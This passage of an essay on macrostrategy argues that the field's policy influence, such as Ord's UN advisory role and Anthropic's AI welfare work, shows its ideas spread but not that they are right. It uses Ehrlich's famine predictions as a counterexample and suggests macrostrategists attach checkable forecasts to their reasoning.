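80,000 Hours concedes that macrostrategists often can't check "whether your conclusions are actually tracking reality", because many of the AI systems and political conditions they write about don't exist yet. It instead cites examples of the field's influence. Bostrom and Carl Shulman were early to argue that AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and Anthropic now works on AI welfare. After Toby Ord wrote *The Precipice*, the UN Secretary-General's office invited him to advise it on existential risk. He contributed to a UN report that recommended regulating AI and creating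 new international institutions to deal with existential risks.

Sandberg's list for FHI is similar. He notes that Britain's prime minister quoted Ord's book at the UN, and that several subjects people once sneered at became respectable. He adds that FHI was often only one of several early groups, and that others did much of the work to build these fields.

This record is good evidence that macrostrategists can change what powerful people discuss, but poor evidence that they are right. An idea can spread because it comes from a famous university, makes a gripping story or suits somebody's interests, whether or not it is true. For example, a company's decision to study whether AI systems have experiences that matter morally doesn't show that any of them do, and nobody yet knows.

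80,000 Hours itself gives the best counterexample. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted imminent global famine in *The Population Bomb*. President Nixon set up a commission on population growth, many Indian states made sterilisation a condition of access to water, electricity or medical care, and China introduced its one-child policy. Judged by its influence, the book was an enormous success, but the fears were wildly exaggerated and the measures did great harm.

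Readers can also draw opposite lessons from the same work. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the politician and economist Andrew Leigh used Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model to argue that governments should steer innovation towards safety. The 2PM newsletter used it to tell executives that slowing down is usually a mistake, even in online retail. The model influenced both, but its conditions support Leigh's conclusion much better.

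An idea's influence is better evidence for it when the people who adopt it have tried to refute it. AI researchers who once doubted that safety was a real subject and now work on it provide some evidence that the early arguments were sound. But this supports the reasons for the sign judgments more than the judgments themselves, since a researcher can agree that AI is hard to control and still disagree about whether to slow it down.

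Macrostrategists could make their reasons easier to check by attaching forecasts to them. In 2014, for example, Bostrom could have forecast how likely it was that the builders of the leading AI systems in 2026 would not understand how those systems worked, and how likely it was that small projects would be among the leaders. The first forecast would probably have scored well and the second badly. He would then have had a reason to keep the argument for slower hardware behind the first forecast and give less weight to the one behind the second.
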